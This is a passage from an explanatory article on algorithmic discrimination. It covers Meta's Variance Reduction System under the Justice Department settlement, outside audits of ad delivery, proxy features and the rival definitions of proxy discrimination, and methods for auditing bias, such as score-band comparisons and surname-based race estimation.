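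The same three researchers later studied education ads and found that Facebook was more likely to show ads for what Corpus and Koenecke call "predatory colleges" to Black users than to white users. In this case, the group that saw more of the ads was disadvantaged.

Comparing paired ads provides good evidence that the platform's predictions cause skew, but it can't show whether those predictions are accurate, because an outside advertiser doesn't know how often people who never saw the ad would have clicked.

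### The settlement between Meta and the Justice Department

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and settled the same week. According to the Justice Department, the complaint alleged disparate treatment, because Meta's algorithms relied on protected characteristics, and disparate impact, because the algorithms affected groups differently. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and agreed to stop using, for housing ads, a tool that found people who "look like" an advertiser's existing customers. ProPublica described the case as the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Act.

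Meta also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts an ad's delivery while the ad is running. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the system was working for US housing ads and would be extended to US job and credit ads over the following year. The settlement covered only housing, so the extension was voluntary.

The VRS compares two numbers for each group. The eligible ratio describes the audience the advertiser asked for. Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the last 30 days, adds up all the ads they saw in that time, and works out what share of those views went to the group. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. (Advertisers call each view an impression, and count two if the same person sees the ad twice.)

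The eligible ratio therefore gives more weight to people who see a lot of ads. Suppose an audience has 1,000 men who each saw 100 ads last month and 1,000 women who each saw 150. Women are half the audience, but their eligible ratio is 60%, so the VRS would treat an ad as perfectly balanced if women received 60% of its impressions. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for Upturn, argues that a fairness goal shouldn't depend on earlier ad delivery in this way.

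The gap between the two ratios is what the settlement calls the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

(This is not what statisticians mean by the word.) The VRS calculates it once for sex and once for race. Meta knows most users' sex because they state it, and estimates their race from surname and postcode. In this invented example, a housing ad goes too often to Black users:

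| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 50% | 30% | 12% | 8% |
| Difference | 10 | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The differences add up to 30 percentage points. Half of that, 15%, is the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible ratios. Halving the sum avoids counting each moved impression twice, once for the group that loses it and once for the group that gains it.

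To reduce the variance, the VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. A machine-learning model predicts whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to help, based on a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance. The system doesn't look up whether a given user is Black or female.

In the earlier auction, multiplying the bid for Beth by 1.3 would raise it to $2.60 and the total value to 0.062, enough to beat the rival. Multiplying the bid for Adam by 0.8 would cut the total value to 0.058, and the job ad would lose the auction to show him an ad. Either change would reduce the share of men in the audience, but only the first would show the job to more women.

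### What Meta had to achieve

The settlement sets the percentage of housing ads that must have a variance under 10%, and a smaller percentage that must have one under 5%. These targets rose in stages during 2023. The table gives them for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the first results from Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance.

| | First target | First result | Final target |
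|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Meta met all four of the first targets, and Guidehouse later confirmed that it had also complied from May to August 2024. These checks were limited. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and supplied the totals for each ad. Guidehouse put those totals into the formula and got the same percentages as Meta, to the first decimal place. This rules out an arithmetic mistake, but not errors in Meta's counts of who saw each ad. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

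### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues ran each of their own ads twice, labelling one copy as a housing ad so that the VRS would apply and leaving the other unlabelled. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label those and may reject unlabelled ones, so they used six ads likely to have a skewed audience: one for a hair product associated with Black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product.

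The researchers uploaded audience lists of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers the location of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers chose lists in which location revealed race. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. Testing six ads for both race and sex, on three audiences each, gave 36 pairs.

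In all 18 tests of race, the VRS reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. The variance for sex was lower to begin with, at under 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 tests.

One step in the method favours the VRS. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of all the ads that had the VRS switched on, which gave 42% for Black users. The average for these ads was therefore bound to be close to the baseline, which was calculated from them. But that doesn't explain why every ad was close to it. Without the VRS, 60–65% of the people shown the hair ad were Black. With it, the figure was 43–44% for all three audiences. The system evidently pulls ads towards a common racial mix, although these tests can't confirm that it is the mix the settlement requires.

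Across the 36 pairs, the copy with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. With a fixed budget, these are nearly the same result. The two copies ran on separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. They may therefore have faced different rivals, but repeating each test three times makes it unlikely that this explains the whole difference.

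Imana and colleagues examined the six pairs that used the hair ad to see which groups lost views. In four pairs, fewer people saw the ad in both of the groups compared, which researchers call levelling down. In another, one group lost many views without a matching gain in the other. These counts come from a corrected version of the paper, because the original miscalculated the figures for men. Six pairs with one ad are too few to show how often levelling down happens, but they show that an ad can meet the settlement's standard while fewer people in every group see it.

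The VRS had much less effect on job and credit ads. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black. That is closer to the result with no VRS than to the 43–44% for a housing label, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit set for housing ads. Meta had said it was using the same system for all three kinds of ad, but only the housing targets were binding, and it never published any for jobs and credit. The comparison used only one ad, tested on three audiences.

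### Gaps in the settlement's measure

The variance counts impressions, but a job seeker cares whether they see the ad at all. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women each get half the impressions, so if the eligible ratios are also equal, the variance is zero. They recommend counting the people reached instead.

The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest alone. To gauge the possible effect, the researchers used about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The final target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of the sample's impressions. For the 5% limit, which 39% of ads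 may exceed, the figure would be 90.3%.

Nobody has shown that Meta did this, and housing ads may not vary in size as much as political ones. But the reviewer could have checked. The researchers recommend setting separate targets for large and small advertisers.

Ebadolahi adds that the VRS covers only sex and race, while the Fair Housing Act also protects religion, disability, national origin and families with children. The VRS also handles sex and race separately, so an ad could reach the right share of women and the right share of Black users but still reach very few Black women.

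### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally between four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. When each group has its own fixed budget, the system does not have to hold back views from one group to balance another.

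This comparison shows that the losses under the VRS came from Meta's design and weren't an unavoidable result of making ad delivery fairer. Employers and landlords couldn't simply copy the method, since platforms don't let US advertisers target housing, job or credit ads by sex or race. But Meta could split the budgets itself, using the race estimates it uses for the VRS.

No such ban applies to advertising for public services, where Corpus and Koenecke tested budget splitting. They worked with a US state agency whose website offers advice and grants to people starting a business. Women own 39% of US businesses, and the agency wanted its ads on Google Search to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024, the agency ran two campaigns with the same ads, search terms and daily budget. It told Google to maximise clicks in one and "conversions" in the other. A conversion was a further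 click on a useful link on the agency's website.

Google labels users as male, female or unknown. Among those it labelled male or female, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the campaign for clicks and 48.6% in the campaign for conversions. Men were more likely to click on the ad, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website. The conversion campaign's target was closer to the agency's goal, and its impressions were split more evenly. Corpus and Koenecke can't prove that the target caused this, because Google doesn't reveal how its auctions work and the conversion campaign's weekly figures moved back and forth.

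The researchers then split the budget by gender. Dividing it only between men and women would have left out users whose gender Google had labelled "unknown", a group that earlier research suggests is more likely to include poor and non-binary people. Google doesn't let advertisers target this group alone, so for six weeks in early 2025 the researchers alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In one pair, half of the money went to women and half to men and unknown users together. In the other, half went to men and half to women and unknown users together.

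| Men's share of impressions | One campaign for everyone | Campaigns that included unknown users | Campaigns for men or women alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Maximising conversions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Running separate campaigns for men and women equalised spending better than it equalised views. When the campaigns maximised clicks, the split reduced men's share of spending from 56.3% to 49.9%. But women cost more to reach, as they had in Lambrecht and Tucker's test, so the same money bought fewer views by women. When the campaigns maximised conversions, women had slightly more of the views before the split, but men had more afterwards. An advertiser who wants equal views has to keep adjusting the budgets as prices change.

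Corpus and Koenecke recommend the version with unknown users as a compromise, because it cost less than targeting men and women alone. Their evidence that it reduces skew is weak. The change from 55.0% to 54.7% is well within the margin of error, as is the change for conversions. The six weeks also fell at a different time of year from the original campaigns.

Both kinds of split campaign cost more per view than the single campaign for everyone. That doesn't contradict Imana and colleagues, who found splitting cheaper than the VRS and didn't compare it with an ordinary campaign. The agency would still have to decide whether to accept a smaller audience in exchange for a more even one.

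### After June 2026

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026. The public record of that oversight ends much earlier. The department's web page on the case lists five reports by the reviewer, the last from October 2024, with an update that December.

Meta has kept its restrictions on how advertisers choose audiences. Its *Special Ad Categories*, which it updated a month before the oversight was due to end, bars advertisers from selecting audiences for housing, job and financial advertisements by sex or postcode and, in the United States, from narrowing them by age. Farah and Jain (2026), in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*, still referred to these categories as in force a month after the oversight was due to end.

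Their notice also announced a change to Advantage+ Audience, a tool that lets Meta's software find the audience. The tool is now on by default for new campaigns in these categories, unless the advertiser has narrowed the audience, in which case the advertiser must choose whether to use it. The end of the oversight probably didn't prompt this, since the marketing newsletter The Thread had reported the tool's arrival in these categories by April, in *Meta's AI comes for housing and financial services ads*. The change could still matter for discrimination, because the VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people eligible to see it, so it would miss any skew that arises when software decides who is eligible.

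It is unclear whether the VRS is still running. Farah and Jain don't mention it, and it isn't listed in Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log of other changes to its advertising software up to November 5. These omissions are weak evidence, because advertisers never controlled the VRS and Meta could switch it off without asking them to change anything. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired campaigns. If the hair ad's audience were 60–65% Black both with and without a housing label, the VRS would probably be off.

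### Job advertisements in the Netherlands and France

Meta introduced the VRS only in the United States. In Europe, it has required advertisers to label job ads since December 2021, which stops them from choosing an audience by sex. But Meta announced no system there to correct how the ads are then delivered.

The campaign group Global Witness placed test job ads on Facebook without targeting either sex, and found that some were shown overwhelmingly to men and others to women. Two European equality bodies then examined Facebook's delivery of job ads in 2025. In February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. In October France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion and called the system indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

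Both bodies held Meta responsible, even though the advertisers had asked for a mixed audience. Neither can force Meta to change its system. The Dutch institute's judgments aren't binding, and the French body issued recommendations and gave Meta three months to report what it would do.

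## Input features that stand in for race, sex and other protected characteristics

When a developer deletes a characteristic such as race from the data, as Facebook did for its job ads, the remaining columns may together hold the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding.

### Recovering a deleted characteristic

A hypothetical lender has equal numbers of customers in groups A and B. In group A, 10% of customers default on their loans, compared with 16% in group B. The lender deletes group membership from its data and keeps postcode as the only input. There are two postcodes of equal size, and group B makes up 20% of customers in the first and 80% in the second. Each group's default rate is the same in both postcodes.

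A model trained on these records predicts the average default rate of each postcode:

first postcode: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 16% = 11.2%

second postcode: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 16% = 14.8%

Neither group defaults at the rate predicted for either postcode. The second postcode gets a higher score only because more of its residents belong to group B. If the lender rejects everyone who scores above 13%, it rejects 80% of group B and 20% of group A. The rejected A customers are no riskier than the accepted ones, but they live in the postcode with more people from group B.

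A postcode alone is a rough guide to group membership, but combining it with other inputs gives a more accurate one. Suppose the lender also has customers' first names and taste in music, and that each of these, like the postcode, indicates the right group 80% of the time. Suppose too that the three inputs are unrelated to one another within each group.

| Inputs | Chance of being in group B if every input points that way | Predicted default for that person | Gap between the groups' average scores |
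|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 13.0% | 0 |
| Postcode | 80% | 14.8% | 2.2 points |
| Postcode and first name | 94% | 15.6% | 3.2 points |
| Postcode, first name and music | 98% | 15.9% | 4.0 points |
| Group membership | 100% | 16.0% | 6.0 points |

Training finds combinations of inputs that correlate with default. Because default rates differ between the groups, these include combinations that reveal group membership, even though the model is never trained to identify members of group B. In this example, the gap in average scores equals the gap in recorded default rates (6 points) multiplied by the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. The postcode alone explains 36% of that variation.

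Removing the most obvious proxy feature may not help much. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that doing so leads the training process to less intuitive proxies. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) gives some idea of how much inputs overlap in real credit files. Federal Reserve economists built a scoring model from 19 inputs and then dropped them one at a time. For most groups, the average score changed by a point or less on a 100-point scale, because the remaining inputs were closely correlated with the missing one.

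### Simple and complex proxies

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, distinguish simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex proxies, which are several inputs that reveal a characteristic only in combination. Their example is a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Once the school has many female graduates, neither its name nor a former pupil's age is a good indicator of sex on its own, but together they identify a man if the former pupil is old enough to have left before girls were admitted.

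A measure of overall association can understate how much a feature reveals about a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset of census records for 48,842 Americans, which researchers often use to test algorithms. One field records each person's relationship to the head of the household. Its value is "husband" for 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" for 2,328 women and three men, so it identifies the sex of about 22,000 people almost perfectly. But the field's other values, such as "not in family", are much less informative. Its overall association with sex is therefore only 0.27 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), and a developer who looked for values close to 1 would miss it.

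Complex proxies are harder to anticipate. Location data precise to the nearest metre can show which public toilets or places of worship someone visits. An advertising system that uses this data to predict clicks could respond to sex or religion even if a developer would not recognise any of its inputs as either. Inputs can also reveal more in combination. Tschantz points out that the language a family speaks at home is a much better sign of immigration when the country they live in is also known.

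### An input that predicts within each group

Some inputs correlate with group membership but also contain information about the individual. Suppose the lender records whether each customer missed a payment last year. In both groups, 25% of those who missed one later default, compared with 5% of those who didn't. A quarter of group A and 55% of group B missed a payment, which produces the overall default rates of 10% and 16%.

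A model that has both postcode and missed payments as inputs gives the postcode no weight, because it adds nothing once missed payments are known. With the same 13% cut-off, the lender now rejects 55% of group B and 25% of group A, and everyone it rejects has missed a payment. The better input narrows the gap in rejections from 60 percentage points to 30, but widens the gap in average scores from 2.2 points to the full 6.

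Whether missed payments are a "proxy" for the group depends on the definition. If association with the group is enough, both inputs are proxies.

### Predictive power that comes from the group

Under Prince and Schwarcz's narrower definition, an input discriminates by proxy only if its usefulness comes at least partly from its connection with the protected group. The statistical test is whether the input still predicts the target once the model takes group membership into account. By this test the postcode is a proxy and missed payments are not, because only missed payments still predict the target.

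Their main example is a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. If the model included data on who carried a variant, membership would probably stop being useful, so it is a proxy for genetic information. But membership would be just as useful if the model included data on everyone's race. On this definition, the insurer isn't discriminating by proxy against Black customers, even if they pay more.

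The Federal Reserve tested credit scores in much the same way, by checking whether the weight on each input would change if the model were fitted in a "demographically neutral" way, for example to people of one race only. Black people's average score was 28.3 points below that of non-Hispanic white people. More than half of this gap arose because Black people more often had short credit files or files with serious problems, which the model scored separately. None of the 19 inputs had a correlation above 0.1 with race.

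When economists later refitted a model of this kind in race-neutral ways, the average score of each racial group changed by less than 0.2 of a point. A model can therefore produce a large racial gap without containing a racial proxy in this sense. This result eases the concern that credit files stand in for race in the score, but it does not show that the gap is fair, because the test does not explain why more Black people had damaged credit files.

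Dropping the average age of a person's accounts from the part of the model that scored people with clean files raised the scores of people under 30 by 5.4 points and those of recent immigrants by 6.7. Refitting the model in age-neutral ways, to stop account age from acting as a proxy for a person's age, had the opposite effect on young people and lowered their scores. Account age distinguished good borrowers from bad ones better among people of the same age than among people of different ages, so mixing the ages had weakened its effect. The rise in young people's scores after dropping account age is therefore not evidence that it had penalised them by standing in for their age.

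Tschantz identifies a technical weakness in the test, whose result depends partly on the training method when an input and group membership predict the target equally well. Some methods split the weight between the two, and others may give all of it to either one.

### Association and influence inside the program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search a program for intermediate calculations that are strongly associated with a protected characteristic and also influence the output. The association must hold in both directions, so a calculation that stands in for race must both predict race and be predictable from it.

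Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends only in two suburban postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly Black. An applicant's postcode could reveal their race, but the bank uses it only to tell whether they live in a suburb, which race doesn't predict. Datta and colleagues count this as harmless. In their second example, a bank uses postcodes to pick out white applicants, but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably refuse. The offers then have no association with race, so somebody who looked only at the results would find nothing wrong, even though the program still separates white from Black applicants.

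This is the main advantage of the definition, but it requires access to the program. The two-way condition can also produce odd results. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A person's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex doesn't reveal the number, so the locker room is a two-way proxy but the number is not.

In practice, associations are rarely perfect, so someone has to decide how strong an association must be for a feature to count as a proxy. On the scale from 0 to 1 used for the census records, the lender's postcode has an association of 0.28 with the group, and missed payments have one of 0.07. A person must then judge whether using the proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave that judgement outside their mathematics.

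### Causal paths

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) start from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They look for "unresolved discrimination", a path of arrows from the protected characteristic to the score that doesn't pass through a "resolving variable". A resolving variable is one that the characteristic affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory.

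In the classic example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Once researchers adjusted for department, women did slightly better than men. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the path from sex through department to admission is acceptable. Someone who thinks the university steered women towards those departments may not accept that path.

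The lender also has to decide whether missed payments are a fair reason to refuse a loan. If they are, the path from group to score that runs through them is acceptable. But if group B missed more payments because the lender had charged its members higher interest, that path may still be objectionable. The path through the postcode cannot be justified in this way in this example, because the postcode has no effect on default.

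Kilbertus and colleagues reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for a different test. It allows every path except those that run through a variable someone has labelled a proxy, and checks whether changing that variable would change the score, including through its effects on other inputs. Weerts and colleagues give the example of software that screens applicants for a programming job. The software may give almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Computer science students start programming earlier, so changing the degree would change the experience, and therefore the score. A check that changed only the degree would miss this effect.

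Both tests depend on whether the diagram is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different diagrams can produce exactly the same data, with unresolved discrimination in one and not in the other, so statistics alone can't always show whether it is present. They also require a proxy to be an effect of the protected characteristic. Tschantz objects to this with the example of an employer who wants to avoid staff with high medical bills and asks applicants whether they are willing to collect shopping trolleys. Willingness would work well as a proxy for low bills even though neither causes the other, because good health causes both.

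| Definition | Postcode | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the group | Proxy | Proxy |
| Predictive power that comes from the group (Prince and Schwarcz, Federal Reserve) | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Two-way association and influence on the score (Datta and colleagues) | Proxy if 0.28 is strong enough | Proxy only if 0.07 is strong enough |
| Causal path without a resolving variable (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Flagged if group membership affects where people live | Flagged unless people accept missed payments as a fair reason |

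*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that no technical method can choose between such definitions, because the choice is political. US courts have treated location and ancestry as proxies for race, but not some hairstyles closely associated with race. The article also questions whether anyone can separate race from its proxies. In the 1920s, when US law restricted naturalisation largely to white people, a federal court asked the Supreme Court whether Bhagat Singh Thind counted as white, describing him by caste, ancestry and birthplace. Officials had used such facts to assign people a race in the first place, so removing them from a model would change more than its use of race.

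In the lender's case, Prince and Schwarcz's definition comes closest to identifying what is wrong with using the postcode, which penalises people for who their neighbours are and reveals nothing else about them. But the definition assumes that the recorded defaults are accurate, and they could be wrong.

### Proxy features and biased targets together

Suppose now that 16% of customers in both groups default, but staff record every default in group B and omit many in group A, so group A's recorded rate is 10%. The target has label bias, and the whole 6-point gap between the groups' recorded rates is an error.

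With no inputs, the model gives everyone a score of 13%, which understates the risk equally for both groups. Adding the postcode creates a gap of 2.2 points between equally risky people in the two groups, and adding the first name and music widens it to 4.0. Each addition also brings the predictions closer to the lender's records, so the model keeps improving by the usual checks.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tests this interaction on seven data sets, one of them used twice. In the training data, the researchers changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as "repaid the loan", to unfavourable ones. They then tested each model on unaltered records. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the model recognised favourable cases in the disadvantaged group than in the other. The second column shows how well the other inputs predict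 group membership, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction and groups compared | How well inputs reveal the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of labels changed | Gap, all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Local violent crime, by ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
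| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Label bias produced the widest gaps where the inputs revealed the group almost perfectly. In the last two rows, even changing every favourable label made no statistically significant difference to the gap. The false labels still did harm in the employment data, where the model became worse at recognising favourable cases in both groups because the inputs did not show whose labels were wrong.

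Eight comparisons between very different data sets are thin evidence on their own, so the researchers also removed the most revealing inputs from the income and employment data one by one. As they removed more inputs, the false labels had less effect on the gap. This is better evidence, since the data and the false labels stayed the same. But changing labels at random is cruder than real label bias, and the "unaltered" records may already have been biased. The reoffending data, for instance, come from the criminal justice system.

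Having few records of the disadvantaged group had little effect by comparison. When the researchers removed all of that group's records from the training data, the gap grew significantly in only two of the eight cases, from 8 to 21 points for income by sex and from 1 to 6 points for the X-rays.

### Why an extra input can make the ranking worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's hospital model selected sicker patients when it had fewer inputs, and they apply the same reasoning to crime. A person's neighbourhood may have little to do with whether they offend but a lot to do with whether the police arrest them. The neighbourhood also affects the person's arrest record, which the model uses as another input.

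Two hypothetical neighbourhoods are equal in size, and half the residents of each are frequent offenders. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, police arrest 40% of frequent offenders and 10% of other residents each year. In the lightly policed one, they arrest 20% and 5%. A court wants to identify frequent offenders but trains its model to predict next year's arrests.

| Resident | Chance of being a frequent offender | Predicted arrest, from last year's record and neighbourhood | Predicted arrest, from last year's record only |
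|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, arrested last year | 80% | 34% | 28% |
| Heavily policed, not arrested | 40% | 22% | 17% |
| Lightly policed, arrested last year | 80% | 17% | 28% |
| Lightly policed, not arrested | 46% | 12% | 17% |

The model that uses both arrest record and neighbourhood predicts arrests more accurately. But it ranks people with a clean record in the heavily policed area above people with an arrest in the other area, although those with a clean record are only half as likely to offend often. The model without neighbourhood correctly ranks everyone with an arrest above everyone without one.

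Among people with a clean record, those in the heavily policed area are more likely to be arrested next year but less likely to be frequent offenders, because more of the frequent offenders there already have a record. Using neighbourhood as an input therefore raises their predicted risk even though they are less likely to be frequent offenders. If most residents of the area are Black, neighbourhood is also a proxy for race, and the model reproduces the bias in the arrests through it.

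### Names, CVs and dialect

Text is especially rich in proxy features. A CV gives a person's name, schools and hobbies, and its style and choice of words can also reflect their sex, class or ethnic background.

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications and trained it on past selectors' decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the selectors apparently had.

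Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The company trained it on CVs received over ten years, most of them from men. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found but couldn't be sure there were no others, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

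The definitions can give different results even for an obvious case, such as the word "women's" on a CV. Almost everyone whose CV contains the word is a woman, but most women's CVs don't contain it, so its two-way association with sex is weak even though it can be decisive for the women who use it.

Dialect is harder to remove than a single word because it runs through whole sentences. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked the models to judge the writers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 69% of these speakers, compared with 62% of standard American English speakers. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for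 28% of African American English speakers and 23% of standard American English speakers.

These models had no record of jobs or verdicts to predict, so the test used by Prince and Schwarcz doesn't apply directly. The association came from the models' training text. The experiment is good evidence that dialect alone can change a model's judgement of a person, but real employers and courts have more information about a person than a few sentences.

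The models Hofmann and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In the newer tests of reward models described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, dialect still affected scores, but not always to its speakers' disadvantage. However, those tests measured how models score answers and did not cover model decisions about the people who write in dialect.

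## How auditors detect proxy targets and proxy features

In the earlier examples of an invented hospital and lender, each patient's true need and each borrower's group were known. Real auditors rarely have this information, so they have to find substitutes for both, which introduce errors.

### Comparing people with the same score

Developers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with its target, group by group. A biased target passes this check, as the health-cost score did. In their *Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues therefore tell auditors to find a recorded measure that is closer to the goal than the target is, and compare groups at equal scores:

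1. Sort people by score into narrow bands, such as hundredths.
2. In each band, calculate each group's average on the closer measure, with a margin of error.
3. Test whether the groups differ at the scores where decisions change, such as the top 2% if those patients get a place.

If average health differs between groups with the same score, one group has to be sicker to get the same help. To check this, an auditor needs people's scores, groups and later outcomes, but not the model's code or inputs.

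The test can mislead if the bands are too wide. Suppose one band covers the top half of the scores, and most of its group A patients are near the bottom of the band while most of its group B patients are near the top. The B patients will be sicker on average even if the score is fair. Successful treatment can also distort the result. If patients with high scores join the programme and get better, their later records understate their original need.

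The measure that auditors use to check a target may also have label bias. Suppose that, at the same score, patients in group A have four chronic conditions and patients in group B have five, but doctors have diagnosed only 80% of the conditions in group B. The records then show four conditions in both groups, and the test finds no gap. When the measure probably errs in the same direction as the target, finding a gap is strong evidence of a problem, but finding none is weak evidence of fairness. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test with several measures, such as diagnoses, blood pressure and blood sugar.

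Some decisions require a different comparison. Nearly every US emergency department sorts patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance. In an audit of the index at one hospital, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team looked for these in the patients' records. The team focused on how often the index missed a critical condition, because a quick first assessment takes little effort and a missed emergency can be fatal. The index identified these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients, although the *Playbook* gives no figures.

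### When no better measure exists

An organisation with no better measure may be able to collect one. One of the *Playbook*'s partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with high blood sugar, but had test results only for patients who had seen a doctor. A model that treated everyone else as healthy would have overlooked people with poor access to care. The partner instead trained a model on tested patients only, used it to score the untested ones, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. In early results, the highest-scoring patients were disproportionately patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods. Untested patients may differ from tested ones in ways the model can't detect, but the home test results would show those differences.

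Other organisations can buy outside data, investigate a random sample, as the IRS does, or use another institution's records, as the developers of Allegheny County's tool did with hospital records of injuries. If nothing works, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest suspending or abandoning the algorithm. An auditor with no second measure can still argue that a target probably understates one group's need, but can't say by how much.

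### Estimating race from a name and address

All these comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Asking people is the most reliable way to find out. Auditors who don't have that information often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the method introduced in the first section. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, described its own version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

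The loan applicant in this example is called Smith. According to the census surname list that the CFPB used, 73% of people with this name are white. The other figures in the table are invented.

| | Share of people called Smith | Members living in the applicant's area, per 100,000 of the group nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73% | 1 | 0.73 | 24% |
| Black | 22% | 10 | 2.20 | 73% |
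| Other | 5% | 2 | 0.10 | 3% |

Each product is the surname share multiplied by the area figure. The products add up to 3.03, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. The name alone suggests a white applicant, but the address makes it about three times as likely that the applicant is Black.

The multiplication assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that broad racial categories can break this assumption. For example, the census counts people of both Indian and Korean descent as Asian, but Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adds voter records showing which surnames are common in which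 places.

The CFPB tested its version on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. In 95% of pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black. The figures for Hispanic, white and Asian applicants were similar, but those for Native American and multiracial applicants were only about 68%. The test left out 12% of the original sample, almost all because their surnames were not on the census list. That may skew the results, since the list omits rare names, including many minority surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

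### Which way the errors run

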